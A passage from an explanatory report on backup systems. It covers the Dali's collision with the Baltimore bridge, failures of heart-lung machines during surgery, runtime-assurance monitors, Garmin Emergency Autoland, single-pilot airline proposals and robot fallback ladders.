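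Restoring power 48 seconds sooner would not have saved the engine, which stopped two seconds before the spare transformer could have taken over, but it would have let the crew try to restart the engine sooner. Power returned at 1:25:58, and the cooling pumps were due to restart at 1:26:43, 21 seconds before the second blackout. If the spare transformer had taken over automatically, the pumps would have been due to restart at 1:25:55, 69 seconds before the second blackout, assuming it still came at the same time.

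A problem with the fuel supply to the two running generators caused the second blackout. Their normal fuel pumps came in pairs and restarted automatically after a power failure. The crew was instead using a flushing pump, which the builder had installed to clear one grade of fuel from the pipes before another went in. It had no backup, and someone had to restart it by hand two decks below the control room.

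When the first blackout stopped this pump, the generators kept running for about two minutes as their fuel pressure fell. The ship's power management system then disconnected them because they were slowing down. It brought a third generator on line within three seconds, but the transformer breakers had opened again, and the electrician had to close the other pair by hand. This took 32 seconds, compared with 58 the first time.

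The crew had relied on the flushing pump for at least seven months. They believed that the normal pumps and pipes held fuel that emission rules barred in some areas, and that bacteria might have grown in it. Cleaning the system would have taken several days. The day before the accident, the ship had a second blackout in port because a generator ran without the flushing pump for about five minutes and then failed.

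The NTSB concluded that the second blackout on the river would probably not have happened if the crew had used the normal pumps. The engine's cooling pumps would then have kept running from 1:26:43, when the ship was roughly 530 metres from the bridge, almost two and a half minutes before the collision. The NTSB did not determine whether restarting the engine then could have turned the ship in time.

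### What the pilots and crew could still do

When the Dali lost power, a side channel had just opened to its right. Water pressing between a moving hull and a nearby bank pushes the bow away from that bank, and the push from the right no longer balanced the push from the left. The bow began to swing right, towards a pier only 60 metres outside the channel.

| Option | Distance left when tried or available | What it could achieve |
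|---|---|---|
| Cancel the engine shutdown | About 950 m | It would have kept the propeller turning, at least until the second blackout, but the bridge team had only six seconds. |
| Steer with the rudder | 740 m | It could oppose the swing, but only weakly without the propeller. |
| Call tugs | About 560 m | The nearest tug that answered was 16 minutes away. |
| Drop the left anchor | 460 m | The pilot hoped it would pull the bow to the left, but there was too little distance for the chain to run out and take hold. |
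| Use the bow thruster, a sideways propeller near the front | 290 m | Nobody had restarted it since the first blackout, and it was not effective above 5 knots anyway. The ship was doing 7.5. |

The distances for the engine and tugs are estimates from the ship's speed.

The bridge team did not know at first that they had lost control of the rudder. Fourteen seconds after the blackout, the senior pilot asked whether the ship still had steering, and the second mate and the helmsman both said it did. None of the steering pumps had power, but the wheel still turned and the ship was holding its course. Half a minute later, the helmsman reported that the wheel was hard to the left and the ship was swinging right. The pilot phoned ashore 12 seconds later. Knowing sooner would not have restored the pumps, but the pilot might have called sooner.

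After the steering pumps started working again, the ship's swing peaked at 7.5 degrees per minute and then slowed. The swing stopped 20 seconds before the impact, and the ship had just begun to turn left when it hit the pier.

Almost a minute after the pilot ordered the anchor dropped, the crew member at the bow reported that he could not open the brake. The ship's recorder picked up the sound of the chain running out only about ten seconds before the impact. The NTSB thought that even an immediate release would not have appreciably slowed the ship or changed its heading.

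Tugs could have helped only if they had still been alongside. Two had pulled the Dali away from the dock, but the crew let them go about 17 minutes before the blackout, as was normal in Baltimore once a ship was steady in the main channel. Ordinary harbour tugs can't safely stay close to a large ship as it speeds up, so an escort all the way to the bridge would need suitable tugs and a slower passage.

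### Clearing the bridge

The pilot's call ashore could still reduce the number of people on the bridge, though it could not prevent the collision. The call lasted about seven seconds, and the dispatcher asked one question, to confirm which bridge the pilot meant.

Under the pilots' association's procedure, the dispatcher was supposed to contact the Coast Guard. While looking up the number, the dispatcher saw the one for the Maryland Transportation Authority, which owned the bridge, and called it first, following earlier training. The authority's duty officer then contacted police at both ends of the bridge, and they blocked all lanes 28 seconds later. The closure came 2 minutes and 22 seconds after the pilot's call.

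Traffic stopped 48 seconds before the impact, and no vehicles were crossing when the ship struck. The NTSB concluded that the quick closure prevented more deaths. It did not estimate how many, but the bridge normally carried more than 34,000 vehicles a day. The association has since changed its procedure so that dispatchers call the authority first.

The closure also depended on luck. The police were there only because of the roadworks, and the bridge had no remotely operated gates or warning lights. On a night without roadworks, the same phone call might not have reached anyone who could stop the traffic in time.

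Nobody passed the warning on to the seven road workers and the inspector on the bridge. The inspector and the police had exchanged phone numbers, but an officer planned instead to drive out to the crew once a second officer arrived to take over the roadblock. The workers were on a break in their vehicles. The inspector ran to a section that stayed up, and one worker escaped from a sinking vehicle through an open window.

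If someone had warned the workers when the police received their instructions, the workers would have had 89 seconds before the bridge began to collapse. The vehicles farthest from safety had about 890 metres to drive. If the workers had taken 30 seconds to understand the warning and set off, they would have needed to average about 54 km/h to reach safety in time. The NTSB says only that they may have had enough time, which is fair because some of the vehicles were towing generators. A radio shared with the police might have saved more lives than anything the crew could do with the ship.

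### The board's findings and the objections

The NTSB found that the pilots and bridge team acted promptly, but that their actions were ineffective because the engine had stopped so close to the bridge. It also found that the engineers responded promptly to the first blackout. It instead criticized how the crew had set up the ship beforehand, calling their use of the flushing pump inappropriate and Synergy's oversight inadequate.

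The NTSB identified the probable cause as the blackout from the loose wire, which led to the loss of propulsion and steering. It listed the bridge's lack of protection and the failure to warn the workers as contributing factors in the deaths.

The ship hit the pier with more than four times the sideways force the pier could withstand. National guidance had recommended since 1991 that owners of older bridges calculate the risk of collapse from a ship strike, but the Maryland Transportation Authority had not done so for this bridge. The NTSB did the calculation after the accident and found that the risk was almost 30 times the guidance's threshold.

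After reviewing the findings, the authority still called the collapse the "sole fault" of the Dali, CBS News reports. The ship's failure did cause the strike, and the risk assessment was not mandatory. But most ship strikes on US bridges between 2002 and 2023 did not involve a loss of power, propulsion or steering, so bridge owners can't rely on better ship engineering to prevent them.

Thirty owners of 68 other bridges had probably not assessed this risk either, and the NTSB asked them to do so. By November 2025, 13 of the 27 owners that replied had finished their assessments, and five of those 13 had at least one bridge above the threshold. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard releases report on Ports and Waterways Safety Act* (2026) announced the report of a separate inquiry, begun in May 2024, into the dangers that larger ships and heavier traffic pose to port infrastructure.

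Insurance Journal reports that the ship's owners have raised problems with the switchboard in a negligence lawsuit. Synergy's responsibility for the pump is also in dispute. The Dali's technical manager told the NTSB that he had not known how the crew was using the pump. But in January 2024 the previous chief engineer had copied a Synergy technical manager into an email saying that the normal pumps were out of use.

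In May 2026 US prosecutors criminally charged two Synergy companies and a former technical superintendent. The charges include misconduct causing death and obstructing the NTSB, and prosecutors accuse the defendants of relying on an improper pump and then lying about it (AP, 2026). Synergy said it was disappointed by the indictment.

In June prosecutors also charged the ship's chief engineer with failing to report the pump to the Coast Guard. According to *Key Bridge collapse probe* (Soisson, 2026), he admitted the violation on 18 June and has an agreement with prosecutors. Agreements of this kind usually lead to charges being dropped if the defendant meets certain conditions.

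The trial of the companies and the superintendent is due in October 2027. To prove that misconduct over the pump caused the deaths, prosecutors may have to show that the ship could have missed the pier if the second blackout had not happened. The NTSB did not resolve that question.

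## Heart-lung machine failure during surgery

A perfusionist works beside the heart-lung machine, whereas the Dali's engineers had to restart a fuel pump two decks below their control room. The perfusionist also keeps a hand crank nearby in case the machine's pump stops. *Standards and Guidelines for Perfusion Practice* (2023), from AmSECT, the US professional society for perfusionists, requires cranks to be readily available whenever a patient is on the machine, along with backup power, backup gas and support staff on site.

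### What the machine does and why surgery cannot pause

Blood drains from the patient's large veins through the venous line into a reservoir. A pump pushes the blood through an oxygenator, which adds oxygen and removes carbon dioxide, and then through the arterial line back into the patient. A heat exchanger cools or warms it on the way.

Cardiopulmonary bypass lets the team stop the heart so that the surgeon can work on it while it is still and free of blood. *Simulated cardiopulmonary bypass* notes that the patient's life then depends on the perfusionist's skilled actions. The safe state is a patient whose own heart is beating strongly enough to sustain circulation, and reaching it may take a long time. A surgeon who has just opened a coronary artery to attach a graft must finish the join before removing the clamp that isolates the heart. Even then, a cold heart with an incomplete repair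 may not pump well.

At normal body temperature, the brain can go only a few minutes without blood flow before it is injured. Cooling slows the body's use of oxygen and extends that time, so surgeons sometimes cool a patient deeply and stop the circulation on purpose.

*2024 Electrical-Electronic (HLM)* (2024), an anonymous incident report published by the Australian and New Zealand College of Perfusionists (ANZCP), shows how much cooling can help. During an emergency repair of a torn aorta, with the patient at about 25 °C, the perfusionist smelled burning and found smoke inside the machine. The pump was still running, so the team used it to cool the patient further while colleagues brought in a second machine, already filled with fluid, and went over the plan for the swap several times.

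The pump stopped when the patient had reached 19 °C. The swap took about 6 minutes and circulation stopped for about 20 minutes, but the patient left hospital without complications. At normal body temperature, 20 minutes would almost certainly have caused severe brain injury. The editor of the reporting system warned that another team might have less time to plan.

### Four failures and their fallbacks

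| Failure | Immediate danger | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Mains power | The pump and heat exchanger stop | Battery, then hand crank |
| Main pump or its controller | No blood reaches the patient | Hand crank, then a spare pump |
| Oxygenator | Blood reaches the patient with too little oxygen | A second oxygenator, added or swapped in |
| Air in the circuit | Air can block blood vessels in the brain | Stop the pump, clamp the lines and clear the air |

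If the heart can beat well enough, the team can also respond to any of these by returning the patient to their own circulation.

A bubble detector stops the pump when it senses air, which protects the patient from the air but also cuts off their blood supply. ANZCP's *2021 electrical/electronic* (2021) describes a patient at 36 °C whose pump stopped this way. The perfusionist clamped both lines, found no air and removed the arterial clamp, but the pump would not restart, even with the override. The perfusionist cranked the pump by hand and called for help, and the team moved the tubing to a spare pump. The reported downtime was about 30 seconds.

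### A pump failure step by step

Royal Melbourne Hospital's *RMH Pump failure* (2022) sets out a protocol for this emergency, and *Electrical failure during cardiopulmonary bypass* (2016), a case report from Ankara, explains how a team can divide the work. Together they give roughly this sequence:

1. The perfusionist or a colleague clamps the venous line immediately.
2. The perfusionist turns the pump with the crank, in the correct direction.
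3. Once blood is flowing, a helper opens the venous clamp and adjusts it to keep the reservoir level steady.
4. The perfusionist checks the flow meter and keeps the oxygen saturation of the returning blood above 60%. The surgeon can feel the aorta to judge whether enough blood is getting through.
5. Someone switches the pump off, waits 60 seconds and restarts it. If that fails twice, the team fits a spare pump.
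6. If no repair is in sight, the surgeon and anaesthetist try to get the patient's own heart working.

Clamping the venous line comes first because blood keeps draining out of the patient after the pump stops. An adult has roughly 5 litres of blood, and the machine moves about that much each minute. If the venous line drained at only half that rate, the patient would lose 1.25 litres, a quarter of their blood, in 30 seconds. But someone who hand-cranked the pump at full flow with the line still clamped would empty a reservoir holding one litre in 12 seconds and then start pumping air.

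A mains failure should be less urgent, because modern machines have a battery. Under the Melbourne protocol, staff switch off secondary devices to save the battery's charge. *Complete Electrical Failure during Cardiopulmonary Bypass* (1995) describes a total loss of power to an older machine. During a heat wave, a hospital lost its mains supply and then its generators while a patient's heart was stopped. The team cranked the machine by hand for several minutes until someone brought a battery pack. The surgeon worked by flashlight, and staff collided in the dark corridors.

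The surgeon had finished one graft and had not yet opened the next artery, so the team could remove the clamp and try to restart the heart. At 33 °C the heart did not beat at first, and the machine could not warm the patient without electricity. Drugs got the heart working, and the patient came off bypass 42 minutes after the generators failed, ten minutes before power returned. The surgeon then finished the operation, and the patient went home eight days later.

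The portable battery could run the main pump for 50 to 55 minutes, but only 30 to 35 if it also powered two other pumps and a lamp. Powering everything might have drained it before the heart was ready. The case report recommends cranking the secondary pumps by hand and saving the battery for the main one. It estimates that a perfusionist can crank for about 15 minutes before tiring, so hand cranking gives the team time to find another solution but isn't enough by itself for a long operation.

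In the Ankara case, the backup supply failed. Staff had plugged in a new navigation device for brain surgery, which cut power to the protected sockets serving the heart-lung machine. The lights and monitors kept working. Moving the plugs to ordinary sockets did not restart the machine, so the team cranked the pump by hand for ten minutes and then took the patient off bypass. The surgeon had already completed the repair and removed the clamp, which made coming off bypass much easier than it would have been an hour earlier.

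### What drills show about hand cranking

In *Quantitative evaluation of hand cranking a roller pump* (2008), Tomizawa, Tokumine and colleagues had volunteers at a perfusion seminar crank for one minute on a simulator. The volunteers could reach the target flow without practice but needed practice to control the venous clamp. Years of work, number of operations and previous cranking experience did not predict who did well. According to the Ankara report, flow in the second half of the minute was lower than desired.

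These findings fit Bainbridge's argument that supervising a machine doesn't maintain the skills needed to take over from it. They also show that "hand cranking" includes an easy task, turning the handle, and a hard one that people wouldn't practice in a drill where they only turned the handle.

Less experienced staff can take much longer. *Comprehensive assessment of a nationwide simulation-based course for artificial life support* (Puslecki, Dabrowski and colleagues, 2021) reports on a course that trained 115 Polish physicians in extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), a longer-term form of heart or lung support used in intensive care. More than half had never worked with ECMO. In a simulated pump failure, the physicians took an average of 200 seconds to switch to the hand crank, and times ranged from 80 to 450 seconds.

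The physicians' average rating of their own technical skills rose from about 1 to more than 4 out of 5 after the three-day course. Someone can feel competent and still need over three minutes, which would be dangerous for a warm patient with no heartbeat. The delay can be less harmful for an ECMO patient who has some circulation of their own. *Barriers to and Facilitators of Implementing Team-Based Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation Simulation Study* cites a randomised trial in which clinicians who practised simulated ECMO emergencies improved their technical and teamwork skills. None of these studies measured whether patients in real emergencies did better.

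### Replacing an oxygenator

A hand crank can turn a failed pump, but it cannot replace a failed oxygenator. To change an oxygenator, the team normally takes the patient off bypass, clamps and cuts the tubing, connects a new device, and removes the air from the circuit before restarting. Before doing this, they must confirm that the oxygenator is at fault, because a loose gas connection or light anaesthesia can look similar. Some teams have replaced an oxygenator and only later found that the problem had another cause.

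Oxygenators often fail gradually, which gives the team more time than a pump that stops. *Failure to oxygenate during cardiopulmonary bypass; treatment options and intervention algorithm* (Matte, Regan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 7-kilogram child at Boston Children's Hospital whose blood oxygen pressure fell from 250 to 98 mmHg over 37 minutes. The team kept bypass running and attached a second oxygenator to a side branch of the circuit. Blood from the second oxygenator returned to the reservoir, so the blood reaching the failing one was already partly oxygenated.

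The oxygen pressure rose above 200 mmHg, but the original oxygenator could handle only 1,500 millilitres of blood a minute. Of this, 640 millilitres went through the second oxygenator and 860 reached the child. That was enough for this patient, but not for one who needed nearly the full 1,500. Matte and colleagues now prefer to draw blood for the second oxygenator from the venous line, which avoids reducing the flow to the patient.

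Another solution is to build connectors into every circuit so that staff can add a replacement alongside the failed oxygenator without stopping bypass. A team published this technique in 2002. Willcox (2023), in *Oxygenator failure*, asks why it is not universal, and argues that a hospital could struggle to defend itself if a patient were harmed by an interruption it might have avoided. Matte and colleagues reply that the failure is rare, while extra connectors add a small risk to every operation. In many modern circuits, the new connection would also come after the last filter, so nothing would catch debris or bubbles from it.

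In more than 13,000 bypass operations over 15 years, the Boston hospital recorded seven suspected oxygenator problems and never had to replace an oxygenator in an emergency during bypass. This supports Matte and colleagues' caution for a hospital with several perfusionists and regular drills. Willcox's argument is stronger where one perfusionist works alone, because replacing an oxygenator takes more people than cranking the pump by hand.

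### How often bypass goes wrong

Three national surveys give a rough idea of how often incidents occur. The most recent, from Japan, is *Current status and trends in the safety management of cardiopulmonary bypass* (Tomisada, Kodama and colleagues, 2025). *The current status of the safety management in practices of cardiopulmonary bypass* (Takai, Anno and colleagues, 2016) covers an earlier period in Japan. *Retrospective Survey of Monitoring/Safety Devices and Incidents of Cardiopulmonary Bypass* (2007) gives figures for France, which are now dated.

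| Country and years of operations | Institutions that replied | Reported frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, 2019–2020 | 441 of 656 (67.2%) | Serious accidents in at least 0.03% of operations a year, or about 1 in 3,300 |
| Japan, 2011–2012 | 423 of 552 (76.6%) | Events of any severity in 1.8% of operations |
| France, 2005 | 57 of 66 (86%) | An incident in 1 of 198 operations and a death in 1 of 4,864 |

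The rows can't show a trend because the surveys defined incidents differently. The surveys also counted many problems besides machine failures. The most common incident in France was a bad reaction to protamine, a drug that restores normal clotting after bypass.

The Ankara report cites a 2002 estimate that electrical failure alone occurs in 1 in 1,000 operations, and its own hospital had one such failure in 2,000 operations. Most of these failures are brief or happen when a backup is working. ANZCP's editor wrote that the Australasian reporting system had received no reports of a permanent loss of all power in the two decades before the 2024 case.

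The true rates are probably higher. Willcox and Baker (2020) note in *Incident Reporting in Perfusion* that fewer than half of the incidents in a clinical registry for Australia and New Zealand also reached the reporting system. They surveyed 198 perfusionists on the system's mailing list in August 2019, and 98 replied. Of the 95 still practising, 85% said they were likely to report an incident, but only 22% had done so in the past year. A quarter of the Australians but none of the New Zealanders named their unit's culture as a barrier to reporting.

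### Why the fallback often works

The perfusionists in these cases had several advantages over the crews on the Dali and Ethiopian flight 302. The crank was close by and they could turn it, whereas the crew of flight 302 could not turn the 737's trim wheel. The task was narrow, many perfusionists had practised it, and the rest of the team was in the room. In both the 1995 and Ankara cases, the fallback was needed only until the patient's own heart could take over.

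When an oxygenator fails, the room and the team are the same but the task is harder. Many perfusionists have never replaced one. Willcox found US reports in which staff considered a replacement but kept using the faulty device, sometimes while the patient's blood oxygen was very low. Matte and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate, also historical now, that one patient a month died in the United States as a result of oxygenator replacement during bypass or ECMO. The contrast suggests that a fallback within reach helps little unless staff can carry it out quickly.

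Published cases make the fallback look more reliable than it is, because teams are more willing to describe a rescue than a death. In 2023, Willcox wrote that half of the previous six months' reports to the Australasian system were near misses and the other half had caused no discernible harm, so either no patient was harmed in that period or nobody reported it. The French survey did record deaths and severe permanent injuries, and concluded that better use of monitoring and safety devices could probably have prevented most of them, apart from those due to protamine.

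Training also varies. The Boston perfusionists practise emergencies at least every four months, and Willcox mentions a hospital that runs weekly drills but doubts that many others do. AmSECT's *FMEA Archives*, a collection of analyses of how bypass can fail, includes one on how perfusionists' skills decay. *Evaluation of Knowledge, Attitudes, and Experiences of Perfusionists* surveyed 109 perfusionists in Turkey, of whom 52.3% had encountered bubbles between the oxygenator and the arterial filter and 67% said they could deal with them. Even a well-practised team may have to use unfamiliar parts, a hazard that Orrum's *Annual Report 2026* (2026) identifies in US incident reports.

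Backup equipment can fail unnoticed too. ANZCP's *PIRS 2025 Electrical Electronic (powersupply)* (2025) describes a perfusionist who hurriedly prepared a standby machine during an emergency operation and forgot to plug it in. Five hours later its battery was nearly flat. The machine sounds an alarm if someone unplugs it while it is on, but if someone starts it unplugged, it shows only a small grey notice until the battery is critically low. The department's power checklist applied only inside the operating theatre, and the standby machine was in the pump room.

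## Automatic backups that finish the task: runtime assurance and Emergency Autoland

The hand crank on a heart-lung machine works only if someone notices that the pump has stopped and starts turning. Runtime assurance gives both jobs to a machine. It has three parts:

- A complex controller does the normal work. It may be a neural network or other software that engineers can't test in every situation.
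- A backup controller can do much less, perhaps only brake or hold a level course, but it is simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly.
- A monitor keeps calculating whether the backup could still reach a safe state. It switches to the backup while this is still possible.

The monitor can catch some silent failures because it doesn't have to work out what is wrong with the complex controller. If a car is heading too fast towards an obstacle, the monitor switches to the backup whether or not the main software has reported a fault. But the monitor needs correct measurements and a realistic estimate of what the backup can do.

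### How early the monitor must act

A vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a point it must not pass, and its backup system slows it at 3 m/s². The braking distance is 15² / (2 × 3), or 37.5 metres. If detecting the danger takes half a second, the vehicle covers another 7.5 metres before braking. If a person has to brake and takes five seconds longer to start, it covers a further 75 metres.

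| Fallback | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Distance at which the monitor must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic backup | 7.5 m | 37.5 m | 45 m |
| Person | 82.5 m | 37.5 m | 120 m |

With a sensor range of 100 metres, the vehicle could travel at 23 m/s if it relied on the automatic backup, but it would have to slow to about 13 m/s for the person to be a usable fallback.

A warning at 120 metres also causes false alarms. Suppose the main controller normally brakes at a gentle 2 m/s² and stops two metres short of the limit. It starts braking about 58 metres from the limit, so the automatic backup never has to step in, but the person would get a warning before every ordinary stop. People who hear a warning that often are likely to stop acting on it. Delaying the warning until something is clearly wrong would leave the person less than five seconds.

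### How Emergency Autoland works

Emergency Autoland, a backup system the avionics company Garmin makes for small aircraft, has to find an airport and land there because an aircraft can't just brake in midair. It resembles runtime assurance, except that the controller that may fail is the pilot and the backup is complex.

The US regulator's summary, FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, lists three ways to activate the system:

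- A pilot or passenger presses a button.
- The system detects erratic flying, steadies the aircraft and checks whether the pilot responds. If nobody does, it takes over.
- The cabin loses pressure and a separate emergency mode brings the aircraft down. The system then checks for a response in the same way.

Autoland considers only airports with a published satellite-guided approach. It weighs runway size, wind, weather, terrain, distance and fuel, and prefers airports with a control tower. Franklin (2021), in *Emergency Autoland*, an article for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), explains that the system normally considers airports within 200 nautical miles (370 km). If there are none, as can happen over an ocean, the aircraft flies straight and level while the system keeps searching. If the weather at the chosen airport becomes too bad, the system picks another.

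Within 15 seconds of activation, the cockpit screens show passengers the route, the destination and the time to landing, and a recorded voice explains what is happening. Passengers have to keep their hands and feet off the controls, which move by themselves. A front-seat passenger wearing a headset can speak to air traffic control by following prompts on a touchscreen.

The system also sets the aircraft's transponder to the emergency code and broadcasts a Mayday. It then pauses so that controllers can move other aircraft out of the way. Twenty-five seconds after activation, it broadcasts a second message with the aircraft's position, the runway and the minutes to landing. It repeats this information on the emergency frequency and, near the airport, on the local one. After landing, it stops the aircraft, shuts down the engines and warns others that the runway is blocked.

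Controllers can't steer the aircraft, because Autoland doesn't follow their instructions. According to the FAA, it also doesn't avoid other traffic, check notices of closed runways or detect people and equipment on a runway. Its safety therefore depends on people on the ground hearing the messages and clearing the way.

### The first emergency landing

On 20 December 2025, two pilots were flying a Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engined turboprop, out of Aspen, Colorado, with no passengers. A workshop had installed Autoland in the 1984 aircraft in February 2025, according to King Air magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*.

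As the King Air B200 climbed through 23,000 feet, the cabin rapidly lost pressure. The pilots put on their oxygen masks and Autoland engaged automatically, according to AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025). If this installation works as the FAA describes, Autoland should have checked for a response before taking over, so the pilots presumably left that check unanswered. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, didn't mention the check in its public statement.

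The system selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. One of its broadcasts reported that the aircraft was two miles south of the airport and would land in 19 minutes. The aircraft made a wide circle to the southeast before lining up with the runway.

The broadcasts also reported "pilot incapacitation", which was false. Autoland's standard messages give that reason even when the crew is healthy. Another pilot, listening on the emergency frequency, heard someone report the loss of pressure, apparently through an oxygen mask, but heard nothing more after a couple of calls. The tower controller treated the aircraft as having no working radio, cleared it to land on any runway and held other traffic. The King Air landed safely, stopped and shut down its engines. The crew was uninjured, and the aircraft flew to Oklahoma City the next day.

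### The decision to leave it engaged

Buffalo River said the pilots had deliberately left Autoland on while monitoring it, and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned. They were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains, and didn't know why the cabin had lost pressure. The company also mentioned the system's "binary (all-or-nothing) function". The pilots couldn't choose the airport or handle the radio normally without also switching off the automatic descent and landing.

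In *He Says, She Says*, flight instructors Joe and Deanna Casey disagree about the crew's decision to leave Autoland on. Joe argues that the crew should have flown the aircraft themselves. He concludes from thousands of training exercises in rapid pressure loss that pilots do best when they take the controls first and worst when they start by pressing buttons. Deanna considers the decision correct, though not the only correct one. She would probably have switched Autoland off, and she expects future training to recommend doing so.

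Joe's training experience is relevant but doesn't fit the case exactly. The pilots he criticises made mistakes while entering commands under stress, but in Colorado the automation was already flying and needed no commands. Switching it off would have given the crew more to do while they were still finding out what had failed.

A better argument against leaving Autoland on is that the FAA certified it to a lower standard of reliability than airliners' automatic landing systems have to meet. The lower standard was allowed because the safety case assumed an incapacitated crew, The Air Current reports. Phil Straub, the head of Garmin's aviation division, told the publication that a flight that loses its pilots has little chance of ending well.

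Suppose, using invented numbers, that Autoland crashes in one of every 100 emergency landings. It would be much safer for passengers who would otherwise crash nine times in ten, but a bad choice for two healthy pilots who would crash once in 10,000 landings. The Colorado pilots reduced the risk by watching the system, but this protected them least near the ground, where a malfunction would have left them only seconds to take over.

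Ryan reported in *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* that the FAA had confirmed it was investigating. Daleo (2026) reported in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* that by October 2026 more than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland, but the Colorado landing was still its only recorded use in an emergency. One success can't establish a success rate, since a system that worked only half the time would have an even chance of succeeding on its first use. Most of the evidence for Autoland's reliability therefore has to come from testing.

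### Shared faults and wrong switches

A backup is of little use if the original failure disables it too. Suppose a main system fails on one trip in 10,000, and its backup fails one time in 1,000 when needed. If the failures are independent, both fail on one trip in 10 million. But if one in 100 main failures also disables the backup, perhaps through a shared power supply, both fail on about one trip in 910,000, or about 11 times as often.

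Autoland relies on many of the aircraft's own systems. Franklin notes that it needs working Garmin avionics, fuel and controls that move freely, and that mechanical faults may stop it from working. If it loses the satellite signal, the aircraft flies straight ahead and does not try to land until the signal returns. Autoland can replace a pilot who has collapsed, but it would be little help to a crew whose controls had stopped responding, as they did on the Air India A320. In Colorado, the loss of cabin pressure did not affect anything Autoland needed.

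The monitor can also switch when there is no danger, as the stall protection on Qantas flight 72 did. Comparing several independent sensors reduces this risk but does not eliminate it, since the Qantas computers already did so. Making the monitor slower to react would prevent some false switches but also use up part of the time budget. In the braking example, each extra half-second of checking moves the switching point 7.5 metres further from the limit.

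Even a correct switch can cause trouble if the monitor reverses it too soon. Suppose the vehicle starts braking immediately at 45 metres. After one second it is travelling at 12 m/s with 31.5 metres left. The monitor's rule now requires only 30 metres, so the vehicle appears safe again. If control returns to the faulty controller, the vehicle may speed up, forcing the backup to brake again a moment later.

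Something similar happened on the 737 MAX, where the pilots and MCAS kept reversing each other's trim. A designer can prevent this by requiring a much larger margin before the backup returns control, or by keeping the backup in control until a person authorises a restart. Mavridou and colleagues collected requirements that include human authorisation of restarts after failures. Requiring authorisation is reasonable for a vehicle that has stopped, but a pilot who recovers in flight may need control immediately. Autoland lets the pilot take control back at any time.

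### Can automation replace a second pilot?

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one airline pilot fly alone in cruise while the other sleeps, with extra automation to make up for the missing colleague. The pilot would be alone for two to two and a half hours at a time. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) assessed the idea for EASA, using interviews, a pilot survey, earlier research and two simulator experiments.

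| What the second pilot does | Possible substitute | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Notices that the other pilot is ill or asleep | Cameras and other sensors, or visits from cabin crew | No single instrument detects every kind of incapacitation, and visits may come too late |
| Checks decisions and actions | Software for predictable tasks, and self-checking for the rest | Nobody has found a substitute that covers every decision |
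| Takes over | An autopilot that holds the aircraft steady until the sleeping pilot is ready | Grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes |

In a 1971 study cited by Rutten and colleagues, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice when a colleague feigned subtle incapacitation. If a cabin crew member checked on the pilot every 15 minutes, detection would take an average of seven and a half minutes, even if every check revealed the problem. Software could monitor for a lack of control inputs, but a healthy pilot may make none for long periods in cruise. The pilot might therefore have to respond to regular prompts, as some train drivers do.

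Being alone may also make the problem more likely. In one of the simulator experiments, 80% of the crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.

Waking the second pilot doesn't immediately restore a two-person crew. The simulator experiment found no effect of grogginess on how crews handled an engine fire, even though the resting pilot had been awake for less than three minutes. But the experiment had few participants, and something else had already woken that pilot before the fire began. Crews also said it was difficult to work as a team again. In another experiment, most participants struggled to follow a rule that kept the newly woken pilot out of decisions for a fixed period, and several called it unrealistic in an emergency.

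A loss of pressure like the one in Colorado would be especially dangerous if the pilot were asleep. At 35,000 feet, people can typically act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds. In that time, the pilot would have to wake up, understand what was happening and put on a mask. An automatic descent could protect the aircraft, but the pilot would still have to put on the mask.

Cross-checking may be the hardest part of a second pilot's job to replace. One pilot in the experiments, flying alone during a simulated medical emergency, chose the wrong airport for a diversion. The pilots found the error only after the other one returned and they reviewed the decision together. A system like Autoland can fly to an airport when nobody on board is able to, but it does not check a conscious pilot's choice.

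Rutten and colleagues concluded that the proposal "can currently not be demonstrated" to be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. They did not show that it would cause more accidents. They couldn't judge how well the planned systems would work because manufacturers hadn't supplied the details.

EASA responded that it needed more research and new cockpit technology before it could recommend going ahead, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-pilot Operations Research* (2025). The agency went further on flights with only one pilot on board, calling them "not foreseeable in the next decade", according to AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns*. The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, argues that automation can't compensate for a missing pilot without reducing safety. IFALPA represents pilots, whose jobs are at stake, but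 the study supports its view of present technology.

A second pilot does not guarantee that errors will be caught. Air France 447 stalled with two pilots at the controls. A fair comparison would therefore measure how often real crews catch errors and whether one pilot with better automation could do as well. Automation can already do much of the flying, but nobody has yet shown that it can replace a second pilot in catching errors.

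### Fallback ladders in robotics

Many robots have an emergency stop that cuts the power. This is safe for a wheeled robot on a level floor, but an arm may drop what it is holding if its gripper needs power to stay closed. A load falling from 1.5 metres reaches the floor in about 0.55 seconds. A two-legged robot may topple, because its motors have to keep correcting its balance. If its centre of mass is 0.9 metres high and it is already leaning by 2 degrees, a simple pendulum calculation puts it at 30 degrees after about one second, which is too soon for anyone nearby to step in reliably.

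Designers can instead give the robot a fallback ladder, a series of responses that demand less and less working equipment:

1. Continue slowly, or try the failed step again.
2. Stop moving but keep the power on, so that the robot holds its load and balance.
3. Lower the load, or kneel or sit down, and then switch off.
4. Cut the power at once and rely on mechanical protection, such as brakes that springs close when the electricity fails.

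The robot should use the highest step that is still safe, and the monitor has to switch to the next step down while that step is still possible. For example, a robot with a failing battery must start lowering its load while it has enough charge to finish. If the power fails without warning, only the last step, mechanical protection, is left, so it can't depend on software. An automated car that pulls over if it can and otherwise stops in its lane has two such steps. Some software can also fall back by reversing an unfinished change.

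Choosing the right step requires knowing what state the robot is in. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learning-based robots, gives the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The robot may have used an outdated position for the cup, chosen an unsuitable grip or moved too late. Trying again could work if the timing was wrong, but the robot will probably miss again if it uses the same outdated position. The survey also notes that a failure can leave a robot unable to continue its original plan, so designers have to provide for recovery, safe termination or help from a person.

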